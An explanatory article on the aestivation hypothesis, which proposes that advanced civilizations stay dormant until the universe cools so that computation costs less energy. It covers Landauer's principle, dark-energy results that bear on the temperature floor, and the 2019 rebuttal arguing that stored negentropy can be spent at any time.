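# The aestivation hypothesis: would advanced civilizations wait for a colder universe?

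## What the hypothesis claims and the physics it uses

The aestivation hypothesis holds that advanced alien civilizations may already exist but be almost entirely inactive because they are waiting for the universe to get colder. Computing uses energy, and the minimum required falls with the temperature of the surroundings. A civilization that has gathered its fuel and mainly wants to process information would do best to store the fuel and burn it in the far future, when each joule might allow up to 10^30 times more computation. The name comes from the biological term for dormancy through a hot season, which here corresponds to the present era of the universe.

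Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), which takes its title from a couplet by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. In a blog passage that Gizmodo quoted, Sandberg described a civilization that has explored much of the universe and done what it can with nature as it stands, and now has mostly "cultural" things left to do.

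The paper appeared online in April 2017, but the journal version is in volume 69 of the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, dated 2016, so citations disagree about the year. In the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, the economist Robin Hanson puts the journal version a few months after the preprint. Hanson is also a critic of the hypothesis. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, published in *Foundations of Physics*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argued that it overlooks places other than the cold sky where a computer can put its waste entropy.

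### The Fermi paradox

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with first stating the paradox explicitly, in 1975. Planets are common, the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere and plainly permit life, and the universe is very large and very old. Other civilizations should therefore exist, yet we do not see them. The ages of planets make this harder to explain. Rocky planets in our Galaxy are on average about 7 billion years old, so if technology takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it took here, other technological species should on average have a head start of 2.5 billion years.

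*Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) describes the puzzle as a mismatch between the age of the Galaxy and the much shorter time needed to settle it. Michael Hart estimated in 1975 that a wave of ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in about 650,000 years. The average head start is nearly 4,000 times as long.

In earlier work, Sandberg and Armstrong extended the puzzle beyond the Galaxy by calculating that the resources of one solar system would be enough to launch colonizing machines toward practically every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. A civilization that started early in a distant galaxy could therefore have reached us. Under the aestivation hypothesis, one may have done so, and we haven't noticed because its expansion was brief and what it left behind is compact and idle.

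An aestivating civilization is quiet because activity now would waste fuel, and it need not care whether anyone sees it. This differs from the better-known suggestion that aliens are hiding from us. Crawford thinks deliberate concealment is one of only two viable answers to the Fermi paradox, the other being that technological species have always been very rare.

### Six assumptions

Sandberg and colleagues list what has to be true for the hypothesis to answer Fermi's question:

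1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity. The ages of planets make this plausible, and a lead of a billion years would be ample for dominating the local supercluster of galaxies.
2. These civilizations can expand over large volumes and gain control of the contents. Machines that copy themselves would suffice.
3. They have solved their coordination problems. The paper treats a whole civilization as a single agent, in which no faction wakes early and spends the common stock.
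4. A civilization can hold its volume against others, including newcomers that evolve inside it and equals that it meets at its borders.
5. At least some mature civilizations do aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible, in that it leaves the universe looking much as it would have looked anyway.

If early civilizations do not exist or cannot spread, the hypothesis fails, but that would itself answer Fermi's question. Coordination and defence are harder to assess. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković admit that they cannot judge either with confidence, and the hypothesis depends heavily on both, because a single civilization that stayed awake and built conspicuously would undermine it. They argue that dormant civilizations would prevent this. A civilization that plans to wait has reason to leave automatic guards over its territory, and the guards could stop younger species from launching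 self-replicating probes, for example.

The idea of guards is coherent, but they must work for as long as the sleep lasts, which the paper puts at over a trillion years. They must also have let humanity evolve, although the simplest way to prevent trouble from young civilizations would have been to stop them from arising. The paper supposes that guards which tolerate young civilizations would eventually have to cap those civilizations' technology or bring them into the older civilization's arrangements.

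Even if dormant civilizations are invisible, astronomers could test the hypothesis by looking for their interference with natural processes. The civilizations should suppress any process that destroys a lot of the resources they are saving, provided that stopping it uses up less than it saves.

The remaining assumption, that some civilizations choose to aestivate at all, needs a motive. The paper finds one in thermodynamics.

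### Entropy, free energy and negentropy

A small engine can run on the heat that flows from a litre of water at 80 °C to a litre at 20 °C. Mixing the two gives two litres at 50 °C, with the same total energy but no temperature difference within the water to run an engine. Mixing also raises the water's entropy to the highest value possible for that amount of energy. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of the molecules fit the overall state of the water.

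Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, and it can be a small part. The hot litre holds about 250 kilojoules more heat than the cold one, yet a perfect engine running between the two could extract only about 12 kilojoules before their temperatures met. Negentropy is the gap between the entropy a system has and the most it could have at the same energy. For the two separate litres the gap is about 36 joules per kelvin. (Textbook formulas give these figures; they are not in the papers under discussion.)

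Entropy can also be measured in bits, because it is the information still needed to specify the exact arrangement of the molecules. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, the conversion factor between temperature and energy at the scale of single particles. The two litres of water hold roughly 4 × 10^24 bits of negentropy. Using bits lets us measure a store of fuel and a computer's memory in the same units.

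### The cost of forgetting

Suppose a memory stores one bit as the position of a particle in one of two adjoining wells, left for zero and right for one. Erasing the bit leaves the particle in the left well wherever it started. This reduces two possible states to one, so the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy. If they are at temperature T, they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. Rolf Landauer published this principle in 1961.

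At room temperature, about 300 K, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and present computers use about a billion times as much, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025). The minimum is proportional to temperature, so at 3 K it is a hundred times smaller, 2.9 × 10^-23 joules. That temperature is close to the 2.7 K of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe. One joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures at 300 K and 3.5 × 10^22 at 3 K.

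The bound is not in dispute. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) recounts that the first laboratory test used such a particle in a double well, and that the average heat released fell to Landauer's value as the experimenters slowed the erasure. The T in the bound is the temperature of whatever receives the heat, and the argument for waiting depends on what that is.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy dissipated by erasing information, but not by computing as such. Flipping every bit loses no information, since flipping them all again restores the original, but a step that turns two bits into one does, because different inputs can give the same output. In 1973 Bennett, who later co-wrote the rebuttal, showed how to compute without such losses. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return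 its working memory to its blank starting state. In principle, such a computer can dissipate almost no energy if it runs slowly enough.

Reversible computers would still have to erase some bits, for two reasons that Sandberg and colleagues identify. New memory has to start out blank, and blanking it is an erasure. Errors also occur, because heat disturbs stored bits and quantum tunnelling occasionally lets a particle pass through the barrier between the wells. A computer can correct an error by swapping the bad bit into a spare one, but it eventually runs out of spares and has to reset them. However good the engineering, these erasures continue and eventually use up the civilization's stored fuel. Without them, a civilization with reversible computers would hardly need fuel and would have no reason to save it.

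### Reservoirs and heat baths

Bennett and colleagues distinguish two places where the entropy from those erasures can go. A reservoir is a finite system that the civilization controls, such as a battery. A bath is so large that nothing the civilization does changes its temperature, which depends on outside circumstances. (Some physicists use "reservoir" for the infinite system instead.) Dropping a hot iron into a bucket of cold water warms the water, but dropping it into the ocean has no noticeable effect. In this dispute, the bath is the cosmic background radiation, which is cooling as space expands.

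The 2017 paper assumes that the entropy goes into the cosmic background radiation. Erasing information would then take less energy as the background cools, so a civilization could compute more by waiting. Sandberg, quoted in Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping*, advises waiting "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". Critics reply that ordinary matter is still so far from its maximum entropy that it can serve as that sink.

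The original paper acknowledges that a civilization can erase information using resources other than energy, such as a stock of particles whose spins all point the same way. It sets this possibility aside because making such a stock would presumably take work, unless an untapped one already existed in nature.

### An older idea with a different aim

The idea that an advanced civilization might sleep to make its energy last is older than its application to the Fermi paradox. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, asked whether life could continue forever on a finite store of energy in an ever-expanding universe. He assumed that life could adopt progressively colder forms, with all its processes slowing in proportion to the temperature. Each subjective moment then uses less energy, and the moments come less often, so the power that life consumes falls as the square of the temperature.

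Waste heat limits how far a creature can cool. The maximum power that a radiator with a given number of electrons can emit falls as the cube of the temperature, faster than the creature's heat production falls. Below a certain temperature, the creature would produce heat faster than it could shed it. It would have to stop cooling there, keep using energy at a fixed minimum rate, and eventually run out. Dyson's solution was hibernation, with life active for a shrinking fraction of the time while its radiators worked all the time. With the right schedule, total energy use stays finite while the number of subjective moments grows without limit. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, Dyson estimated the total energy needed for all eternity at about what the Sun radiates in eight hours.

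Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, showed that his scheme fails in an accelerating universe. If a constant dark energy drives the acceleration, space never cools below the de Sitter temperature, about 10^-30 K. Life cannot run colder than that without using energy for refrigeration, so an infinite number of moments would need infinite energy.

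They also argued that hibernation fails in any expanding universe. The sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses power and must eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. A mind with finite memory also has to erase old contents to make room for new ones, and erasing uses energy. Vidal, in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), reports that Dyson accepted the point about acceleration but held that life based on analog rather than digital computing could escape the rest of the argument.

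Sandberg and colleagues keep Dyson's idea of hibernation, but their civilization doesn't last forever. It has finite resources and will one day exhaust them. The minimum temperature that defeated Dyson's plan suits theirs, because it sets an end to the waiting. The civilization makes one long pause, rather than sleeping and waking in ever longer cycles to get rid of heat, and then uses its resources to do as much computation as possible. Sandberg and colleagues say the idea came from asking what the best outcome for a civilization would be, and not directly from trying to solve Fermi's puzzle.

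## The case for waiting: more computation per joule

Sandberg and colleagues base their case for waiting on the bit erasures that even a reversible computer cannot avoid. The gain from postponing them depends on how cold the background becomes and how cold the civilization can stay while computing.

### Errors in a cold memory

A civilization uses energy to blank new memory only once, but errors occur for as long as the memory exists. Heat flips a stored bit with a probability proportional to e^(-E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between the bit's two states, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Tunnelling flips it with a probability of about e^(-2r√(2mE)/ħ), where r is the size of the bit, m is the mass of the particle that stores it and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Cooling suppresses thermal errors extremely fast because the temperature is in the exponent.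 It does not affect tunnelling, which only larger bits, heavier particles or higher barriers can reduce.

Sandberg and colleagues estimate how much errors would limit the largest computer they consider. It fills a supercluster of galaxies 50 megaparsecs (163 million light-years) in radius, contains 10^43 kg of matter, and keeps its bits from flipping with barriers as strong as the chemical bonds in diamond. At 3 K, thermal errors limit it to about 10^61 bits. At the lowest temperature the universe will reach, the limit is near 10^75, but each bit would then have to weigh less than an electron. If each bit needs at least one atom, the practical limit is around 10^69 bits, and bits that heavy rarely tunnel through the barriers.

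The error rate can therefore be very low, but it never reaches zero. Dyson pointed out that even solid matter flows like a liquid over about 10^65 years. Quantum computers also make errors, although their basic steps are reversible, and quantum error correction only partly compensates for the temperature of the surroundings.

The argument depends on errors being unavoidable, and these estimates support that. They also show that the number of erasures is a rough measure of computation. If cold hardware makes fewer errors, each erasure supports more useful steps, and the gain from waiting could be larger than the temperature ratio suggests.

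### How cold the background gets

The cheapest way to cool a computer, on this account, is to let its heat flow to the coldest surroundings available, because refrigeration takes work. (The 2019 rebuttal disputes how much that matters.) In the far future the coldest surroundings will be the background radiation, whose temperature falls in proportion as distances in the universe grow. If dark energy is constant, distances eventually grow exponentially, and the temperature follows

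T = T0 e^(-Ht),

where T0 is the temperature today, H is the expansion rate and t is the time from now. At roughly today's expansion rate, the temperature halves every 10 billion years.

The cooling stops at the de Sitter temperature. In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, every observer has a horizon, a distance beyond which signals sent now will never reach them. According to quantum theory, this horizon has a very low temperature, proportional to the expansion rate H of the universe. Sandberg and colleagues put it at 2.67 × 10^-30 K. Once the cosmic background radiation has cooled below that, a computer would have to release its heat into the horizon's radiation.

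They date this moment to about 1.4 trillion years from now. Their printed formula multiplies by H where it should divide. Correcting this gives about 1.0 trillion years, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

Dividing today's 2.7 K by 2.67 × 10^-30 K gives a 10^30-fold gain in computation per joule. In the paper's example, the Earth's mass, converted entirely into energy and used at the lower temperature, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. The observable universe has about 10^28 times the Earth's mass, so the Earth would power about a hundred times as much computation.

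The floor also gives a civilization a reason to stop waiting. If the background cooled forever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and the civilization would never use its stored energy. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Once the background reaches the floor, waiting longer gains nothing, while slow decay continues to erode hardware and data. The researchers suggest that a civilization might reasonably start earlier, at about 10^-8 K, which the background reaches in about 270 billion years. Below that temperature, tunnelling causes more memory errors than heat does, so further cooling no longer helps reduce them.

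A trillion years is short compared with the time a civilization might then spend computing, so it may seem harmless to start now and let the universe cool in the meantime. The authors reply that the return on a joule grows as e^(Ht), so nearly all the value comes at the end. Suppose a civilization spread its whole stock evenly over the trillion years of cooling. It would do 63% of its erasures in the last 14 billion years, and in total it would manage about a seventieth of what it could have done by saving everything for the floor. (This follows from their formula, ignoring waste heat.)

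Supermassive black holes may already offer a colder place to put heat. The paper mentions in a footnote that their horizons are colder than the sky. Its formula gives about 6 × 10^-17 K for a black hole of a billion solar masses, which by its calculation will stay colder than the background for another 520 billion years. A civilization that could use one as its heat sink might get much of the benefit of waiting today. However, a black hole is tiny compared with the whole sky, which limits how fast it could take up heat, and the paper doesn't work out how much computing it would allow.

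### The civilization's own heat

A computer that is doing anything is warmer than its surroundings. It heats up until it radiates energy as fast as it uses it, and the power that a surface radiates rises as the fourth power of its temperature. For a black sphere of radius r that uses power P, Sandberg and colleagues give the temperature as

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_dS⁴]^(1/4),

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated power, and T_dS is the de Sitter temperature. Even a tiny power swamps the floor. A sphere the size of a supercluster that used a single watt would settle at 2.8 × 10^-11 K, about 10^19 times the de Sitter temperature. That is still cold enough for 3.8 × 10^33 erasures per second.

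Above the floor, then, temperature rises as the fourth root of power. The number of erasures per second, P/(kT ln 2), grows as P^(3/4), so using more power speeds up computation. But the fuel E runs out sooner, and the total number of erasures, E/(kT ln 2), falls as P^(-1/4). Cutting the power by a factor of 10,000 makes the civilization ten times colder and lets it do ten times as many erasures in total. If it has a deadline, it can do the most erasures by spreading the fuel evenly over the time available, and the total then grows as the fourth root of that time.

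The formula optimistically assumes a sphere 326 million light-years across that radiates from its entire surface. A real civilization would probably consist of scattered machines with much less total surface, and with a ten-thousandth of the area it would run ten times hotter. This greatly reduces the gain in the Earth example. If an Earth-sized computer spent the planet's mass-energy evenly over 10^33 years and radiated only from its own surface, the formula gives a temperature of about 0.03 K. It would do about a hundred times more computation than at 3 K, far short of a factor of 10^30. Sandberg and colleagues say that real efficiency would be lower but expect the multiplier to remain astronomical, which would require enormous radiators.

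Slowness is a smaller concern. A quantum system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and that time grows as its energy shrinks. For a system with only the thermal energy available at the temperature floor, the minimum exceeds 100 billion years. But the energy in the hardware's mass also counts, and for a single electron it lowers the limit to 2 × 10^-21 seconds. Signal delay is a stronger constraint, because light takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster. A civilization whose goals need constant agreement among all its parts would run very slowly, while one made of many independent minds would be barely affected. Even the slow civilization could send signals across the supercluster about 10^25 times before 10^34 years had passed.

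### Three ways to spend a supercluster

The paper considers three schedules for using up the ordinary matter of a supercluster. Multiplying the first schedule's power by its duration gives a stock of about 1.8 × 10^62 joules, the energy equivalent of 2 × 10^45 kg. Dividing that stock by kT ln 2 at each temperature gives the number of erasures in the table, and the last column compares these numbers with the result of spending everything at 3 K. The powers and the first two running times come from the paper, and the last running time is the stock divided by the power.

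| Schedule | Temperature | Power | Running time | Erasures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 3 K | – | – | 6 × 10^84 | 1 |
| Finish before protons decay | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 10^33 years | 2.5 × 10^90 | 4 × 10^5 |
| Run where tunnelling takes over from heat | 10^-8 K | about 10^10 W | 5.7 × 10^44 years | 1.9 × 10^93 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Run close to the floor | about 2.67 × 10^-30 K | about 10^-75 W | about 10^130 years | 7 × 10^114 | 10^30 |

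The paper gives 10^80 erasures for the first schedule, but its own formula gives about 10^90. This looks like a misprint, since the civilization could do more than 10^80 erasures by using all its energy today. The copy that Sandberg and colleagues deposited in Oxford's repository has the same figure. The paper's totals for the other two schedules, 10^93 and 10^115, agree with the formula.

The schedules differ most in how long they need matter to last. Some theories of particle physics predict that protons eventually decay, which would destroy both the hardware and the fuel, though nobody has observed this. Sandberg and colleagues put the decay at 10^33 years in one place and at least 10^34 in others. Only the first schedule finishes by then. The second would need protons to last at least ten billion times longer, and the third would still be running long after solid matter had begun to flow.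 If protons do decay at around 10^33 years, waiting increases the available computation by a factor of about 400,000, which is large but far below 10^30. A deadline ten times later would raise the factor only to about 700,000.

The coldest schedule would also be extremely slow, because the time needed to radiate away the heat of one erasure grows as 1/T³. For the supercluster, it is about 10^-42 seconds at 10^-8 K but about 10^17 years at 10^-30 K (10^16 years at 2.67 × 10^-30 K). The civilization would erase one bit and then wait millions of times the present age of the universe before erasing another. Even this may be too optimistic, because the blackbody formula applies only to objects much larger than the wavelengths they emit. Thermal radiation that cold has a typical wavelength of about 10^27 metres, several hundred times the width of the supercluster. The 10^30 gain is best read as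 a ratio of two temperatures, since no civilization described in the paper could achieve it in any ordinary sense.

Under the first schedule, the civilization also sleeps for less time. Once the background cools to 7.6 × 10^-6 K, in about 180 billion years by the cooling law, the civilization's own heat keeps it warm and further waiting gains little. Running at the planned power from today until then would use only about two parts in 10^22 of the fuel. That fuel would be spent inefficiently, but the amount is so small that the loss hardly matters. Thermodynamics therefore gives a strong reason not to burn the whole stock now, but a very weak one against keeping a small part of the civilization awake. The waking part would still be hard to see, since its 5.7 × 10^21 watts, the output of one dim red dwarf star, would be spread over a supercluster.

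### If dark energy is not constant

The de Sitter floor exists only if dark energy keeps a constant density, and recent measurements have put that in some doubt. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is exactly -1, the density never changes; if w is above -1, the density falls as space expands, and if w is below -1, it rises, which physicists call "phantom" energy. To test whether w changes over time, cosmologists usually fit w = w0 + wa(1 - a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w0 is the present value of w, and wa measures how much w changes as the universe expands.

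The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. Galaxy clustering preserves a standard length from the early universe, and the apparent size of that length at different distances shows how the universe has expanded. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025), which used three years of data, reported that DESI's map alone only weakly constrained whether dark energy changes. Combined with measurements of the background radiation, the map favored changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a deviation that large about once in 500 tries. Adding supernovae, exploding stars whose known brightness reveals their distance, raised the significance to as much as 4.2 sigma.

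Results from 2026 still hint that dark energy changes over time but do not establish it. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, used all six years of data from the separate Dark Energy Survey. Those data deviate from constant dark energy by 2.2 sigma alone, and by 3.0 sigma when combined with DESI and the background radiation. Leaving out any one kind of evidence gives a figure between 2.3 and 3.2 sigma. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also suggests change. However, *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant preference for change in DESI data alone, and a 2.8 sigma preference when the background radiation was included. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy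 with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026), which adds measurements of how matter bends light, found a combined preference of 2.4 sigma, mainly from measurements of distance.

Cosmologists disagree about DESI's result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced by it, and George Efstathiou of Cambridge as confident that the team has misinterpreted it. The first dark-energy results from DESI's full five-year survey should come in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*. For now, a constant floor is still a reasonable assumption, but less secure than it was in 2017.

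Most of the fits that favour changing dark energy have it weakening today. Taken literally, DESI's best fit has the density of dark energy peaking roughly five billion years ago and falling since. *ΛCDM* (2025) points out that this would mean we live at a very special time. But the formula describes the past and may not hold for the next trillion years.

If dark energy fades to nothing and the universe keeps expanding, there is no lasting horizon and no minimum temperature, but the background cools much more slowly, as t^(-2/3) once matter alone governs the expansion. Reaching 7.6 × 10^-6 K would take a few times 10^18 years instead of 180 billion. The first schedule would still work, with the same gain, because the civilization's own heat sets its temperature. Sandberg and colleagues advise a civilization in a universe without horizon radiation to wait until protons or black holes decay,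 or until its own heat matches the background.

They also considered a Big Rip, in which phantom energy grows until it tears everything apart in a finite time. A civilization would have to spend its fuel before then, but they judge that for plausible values of w the date is so distant that aestivation is still worthwhile. The DESI fits do have w below -1 in the past, but *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) explains that this need not lead to a Big Rip, which requires phantom behaviour to continue indefinitely. A universe that had only a phantom period can still settle down to a constant dark energy with the usual de Sitter temperature floor.

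A collapse would be much worse for a sleeping civilization, and the 2017 paper doesn't discuss one. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted a model in which dark energy decays and found a 93.8% preference for a future with negative vacuum energy, which may end in collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) uses a different model, whose best fit also ends in a big crunch. Both results depend heavily on the model chosen. In a collapsing universe, the background radiation would cool only until the expansion stopped, then heat up as space shrank. A civilization would have to use its fuel around that turning point, and its gain would be limited to what the cooling had provided by then. If it slept for the full trillion years, the collapse might destroy it before it woke.

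## The 2019 rebuttal: why stored order can be spent at any time

Hanson raised the central objection with Sandberg almost three years before the 2017 paper appeared. In June 2014 the two were discussing far-future computers on the Extropy mailing list, and Hanson recommended moving unwanted bits into a store of negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and its maximum. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, asked whether it doesn't take kT ln 2 of energy to make a bit of negentropy at the current temperature. Hanson answered that total energy never changes, so nobody has to use it up. He said the scarce resource is free energy, which a careful user can use to erase the same number of bits at a wide range of temperatures.

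Hanson attributes kT ln 2 to the definition of temperature, which relates a change in a body's energy to the change in its entropy. Removing one bit of entropy from a body as heat also removes kT ln 2 joules of energy. That energy still exists elsewhere, and a reversible transfer uses up no free energy.

Sandberg could see how to do this with a blank memory, by swapping the unwanted bit for a zero in a step that can always be reversed. "But how do I *reversibly* dump a bit into the cosmic background radiation?" he asked. He accepted that a supply of angular momentum could also absorb entropy without using energy, but he compared it to the blank memory because the entropy never leaves the system. He also suspected that such stores would take more resources to make now than in the far future, when the universe will be colder. Hanson (2014) replied in the same thread that stores of negentropy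 are in general equivalent to big memories filled with zeros.

### A model in which waiting pays

The 2017 paper doesn't specify a model in enough detail to test, so Bennett and colleagues built one. They first summarized the argument, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary was fair. He and his co-authors also answered questions by email, but Bennett and colleagues warn readers not to assume that Sandberg's team endorsed the model.

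The model has four parts:

- a memory tape that starts out blank and slowly fills with random bits as the civilization's computers make errors
- a reservoir that can do a great deal of work but can absorb almost no entropy
- an infinite heat bath, standing for the cosmic background radiation, whose temperature T falls over time
- a bit eraser, which works like an ideal refrigerator and pumps entropy out of the tape and into the bath.

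Erasing N random bits removes kN ln 2 of entropy from the tape. Neither the reservoir nor the eraser can absorb this entropy, so it goes into the bath, along with the NkT ln 2 of heat that Landauer's principle requires. The reservoir must supply that energy as work. A reservoir holding energy E can therefore power E/(kT ln 2) erasures, and if T falls by a factor of 10^30, the number of erasures rises by the same factor. In this model, Sandberg and colleagues are right, and the civilization should wait.

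The reservoir could do so much work while absorbing so little entropy only if it had just a few possible states with enormous energy gaps between them, but ordinary matter has a vast number of states. Bennett and colleagues trace the mistake to treating all of a reservoir's energy as free energy, which would mean the reservoir could hold no disorder.

### One bit of order for one bit of error

A real reservoir has entropy S and could hold up to S_max at the same energy, so it can absorb up to (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) bits of entropy from the memory tape. This is its negentropy in bits, so one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error. The 2017 paper allowed that such stores might exist untapped in nature. Bennett and colleagues reply that today's universe is full of them, since so much of its matter is out of equilibrium with its surroundings.

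Take two equal blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, each with heat capacity C (the energy needed to warm it by one degree). An ideal engine runs on the heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one and powers the bit eraser, which pushes the tape's entropy into the cold block. Blank and random tapes have the same energy, so the blocks keep all of theirs and both end up at 250 K. Their combined entropy has risen by C ln(250²/(400 × 100)), or about 0.45C. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 0.64 C/k erasures. If each block has the heat capacity of a litre of water, that is about 2 × 10^26 bits. (The temperatures are an illustration and do not come from the paper.)

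This calculation doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky. The blocks could be used to erase as many bits today, with the background at 2.7 K, as in a trillion years. A civilization that holds such blocks gains nothing by waiting to use them. If the blocks aren't perfectly insulated from each other, waiting reduces the number of bits they can be used to erase, because heat leaks between them and narrows their temperature difference.

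### When a colder sky helps

Once the blocks have reached the same temperature, they can do no more work on their own. They are still much warmer than the sky, though, and an engine can run on that difference. Here the background temperature does matter. For a reservoir of heat capacity C at temperature T_R and a bath at T, Bennett and colleagues derive the maximum number of erasures:

N = (C/(k ln 2)) (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

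The 2019 rebuttal compares a "greedy" civilization, which uses any temperature difference as soon as it appears, with a "patient" one, which waits for the bath to reach its lowest temperature. If the reservoir starts at 300 K and the bath falls from 3 K to 3 × 10^-30 K, the greedy civilization performs 136 C/k erasures at the start, where C is the reservoir's heat capacity and k is Boltzmann's constant. This cools its reservoir to 3 K. The patient civilization performs 1.4 × 10^32 C/k erasures, about 10^30 times as many.

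The greedy civilization gains almost nothing from the later cooling. Each time the bath cools slightly, it creates a small temperature difference, but the number of erasures this allows grows with the square of the drop. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps but quarters the erasures from each, so the total halves. By the formula, acting every time the bath's temperature halved would add about 44 C/k over the trillion years. Acting at every 1% fall would add only 0.5 C/k, and acting continuously would add nothing.

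So waiting does bring a gain for this kind of resource. The rebuttal depends on the further claim that using up internal differences first does not forfeit this gain, and the formula supports that claim. Suppose the owner of the 400 K and 100 K blocks leaves them alone until the sky has cooled to T, then runs each one against the sky. The total number of erasures is (C/(k ln 2)) [500/T − 2 − ln(40,000/T²)], with T in kelvin. If the owner first lets the blocks drive 0.64 C/k erasures between themselves and then waits, the total for both stages is exactly the same, because each bit erased early reduces the later total by one bit. Erasing the same bit early by sending its entropy into a 3 K sky would instead give up about 10^30 later erasures.

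The example also shows that the rebuttal doesn't prove a civilization could have the whole 10^30-fold gain today. The blocks yield 0.64 C/k erasures now, but more than 10^32 C/k if the civilization saves their heat until the sky is coldest. A civilization can be active now without losing anything, but if it has only these blocks, nearly all the erasures they could ever make possible are still in the far future.

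### Enclosing the background radiation

According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization that has exhausted its reservoir could build a large, insulated container holding only radiation at the temperature of the sky. This container is a new, much colder reservoir, and an engine can run between it and the old one until their temperatures are equal. The civilization can then repeat the process with another container for as long as it can find more matter for the walls.

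A civilization keeps control of photons that it holds in a container. Their energy and the entropy added to them both stay inside, so the civilization can reverse the process and still gain from a colder sky later. This partly answers Sandberg's 2014 question, because the civilization can recover a bit from the container, though not from the open sky.

The containers would have to be enormous, because cold radiation holds very little heat. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, a cube of radiation at 2.7 K would have to be about 400 kilometres on a side to match the heat capacity of one litre of water. The paper says that a small amount of inert insulating matter would be enough, but it doesn't estimate how much wall a useful container needs, and it lists the ultimate limits of insulation as an open question.

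The natural objection is that the containers would leak. Heat that escapes into the open sky at today's temperature can no longer be used for later erasures, which weakens the case for filling containers with waste heat and keeping them for a trillion years. A sleeping civilization would have the same problem if it stored its energy as heat, but it could instead store cold fuel, which needs almost no insulation. Leakage is less of a problem for the two-block argument, because those blocks were already leaking and using them promptly saves what would otherwise be lost.

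In thermodynamics, a "reversible" process is one that creates no new entropy. The civilization doesn't have to run it backwards, so it can keep the results of its computing while the entropy stays in the reservoir. This answers another objection, that a reversible process achieves nothing because undoing it would also undo the computation.

From all this Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to delay its erasures until two conditions hold:

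1. It controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop every process that creates entropy, both within the matter and between the matter and the background radiation.
2. That matter has reached a single internal equilibrium, so that no differences remain for it to use.

The universe today is far from meeting either condition. Stars radiate light into cold space, and almost none of their matter is in equilibrium. The first condition also gives a civilization a motive to seize matter early. Both conditions apply to goals other than computing. A civilization that wanted to arrange galaxies as works of art would lose negentropy to friction instead of memory errors, and the same reasoning would apply.

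### Running cold and running slowly

Sandberg and colleagues wrote that cooling is "itself dissipative" because it means working against a hot environment, and that the most efficient method is to connect the computer to the coldest natural bath. Bennett and colleagues reject both statements. A refrigerator needs negentropy but doesn't have to destroy it. A battery could drive an ideal refrigerator that pumps heat between two bodies at the same temperature, leaving one cold and the other hot. An engine could later use that temperature difference to recharge the battery. Letting heat flow freely from a warm computer into a cold bath creates entropy for no benefit.

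A civilization that wants fewer thermal errors can therefore refrigerate its memory now. This reduces the number of erasures, but not the total energy each one takes. If the memory is at 0.03 K and the sky at 3 K, erasing a bit releases a hundredth as much heat inside the refrigerator as it would at 3 K, but an ideal refrigerator must do work equal to 99 times that heat to push it out. The total heat that reaches the sky is still kT ln 2 at 3 K. Reducing the energy per erasure requires a colder place to put the entropy.

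The rebuttal also identifies a source of entropy that the 2017 paper leaves out. In the most realistic models of reversible computing, heat jostles the machine's parts back and forth, and a slight push moves the calculation forward. That push creates a kind of friction, which produces entropy per step in inverse proportion to the time allowed for the step. A slower step therefore loses less negentropy to friction, but it also collects more errors, which accumulate at some constant rate. If friction uses a/τ of negentropy per step and errors use bτ, where τ is the time per step, the total is smallest at τ = √(a/b). Hardware that makes a hundredth as many errors should run at a tenth of the speed, and each step will then use a tenth as much negentropy.

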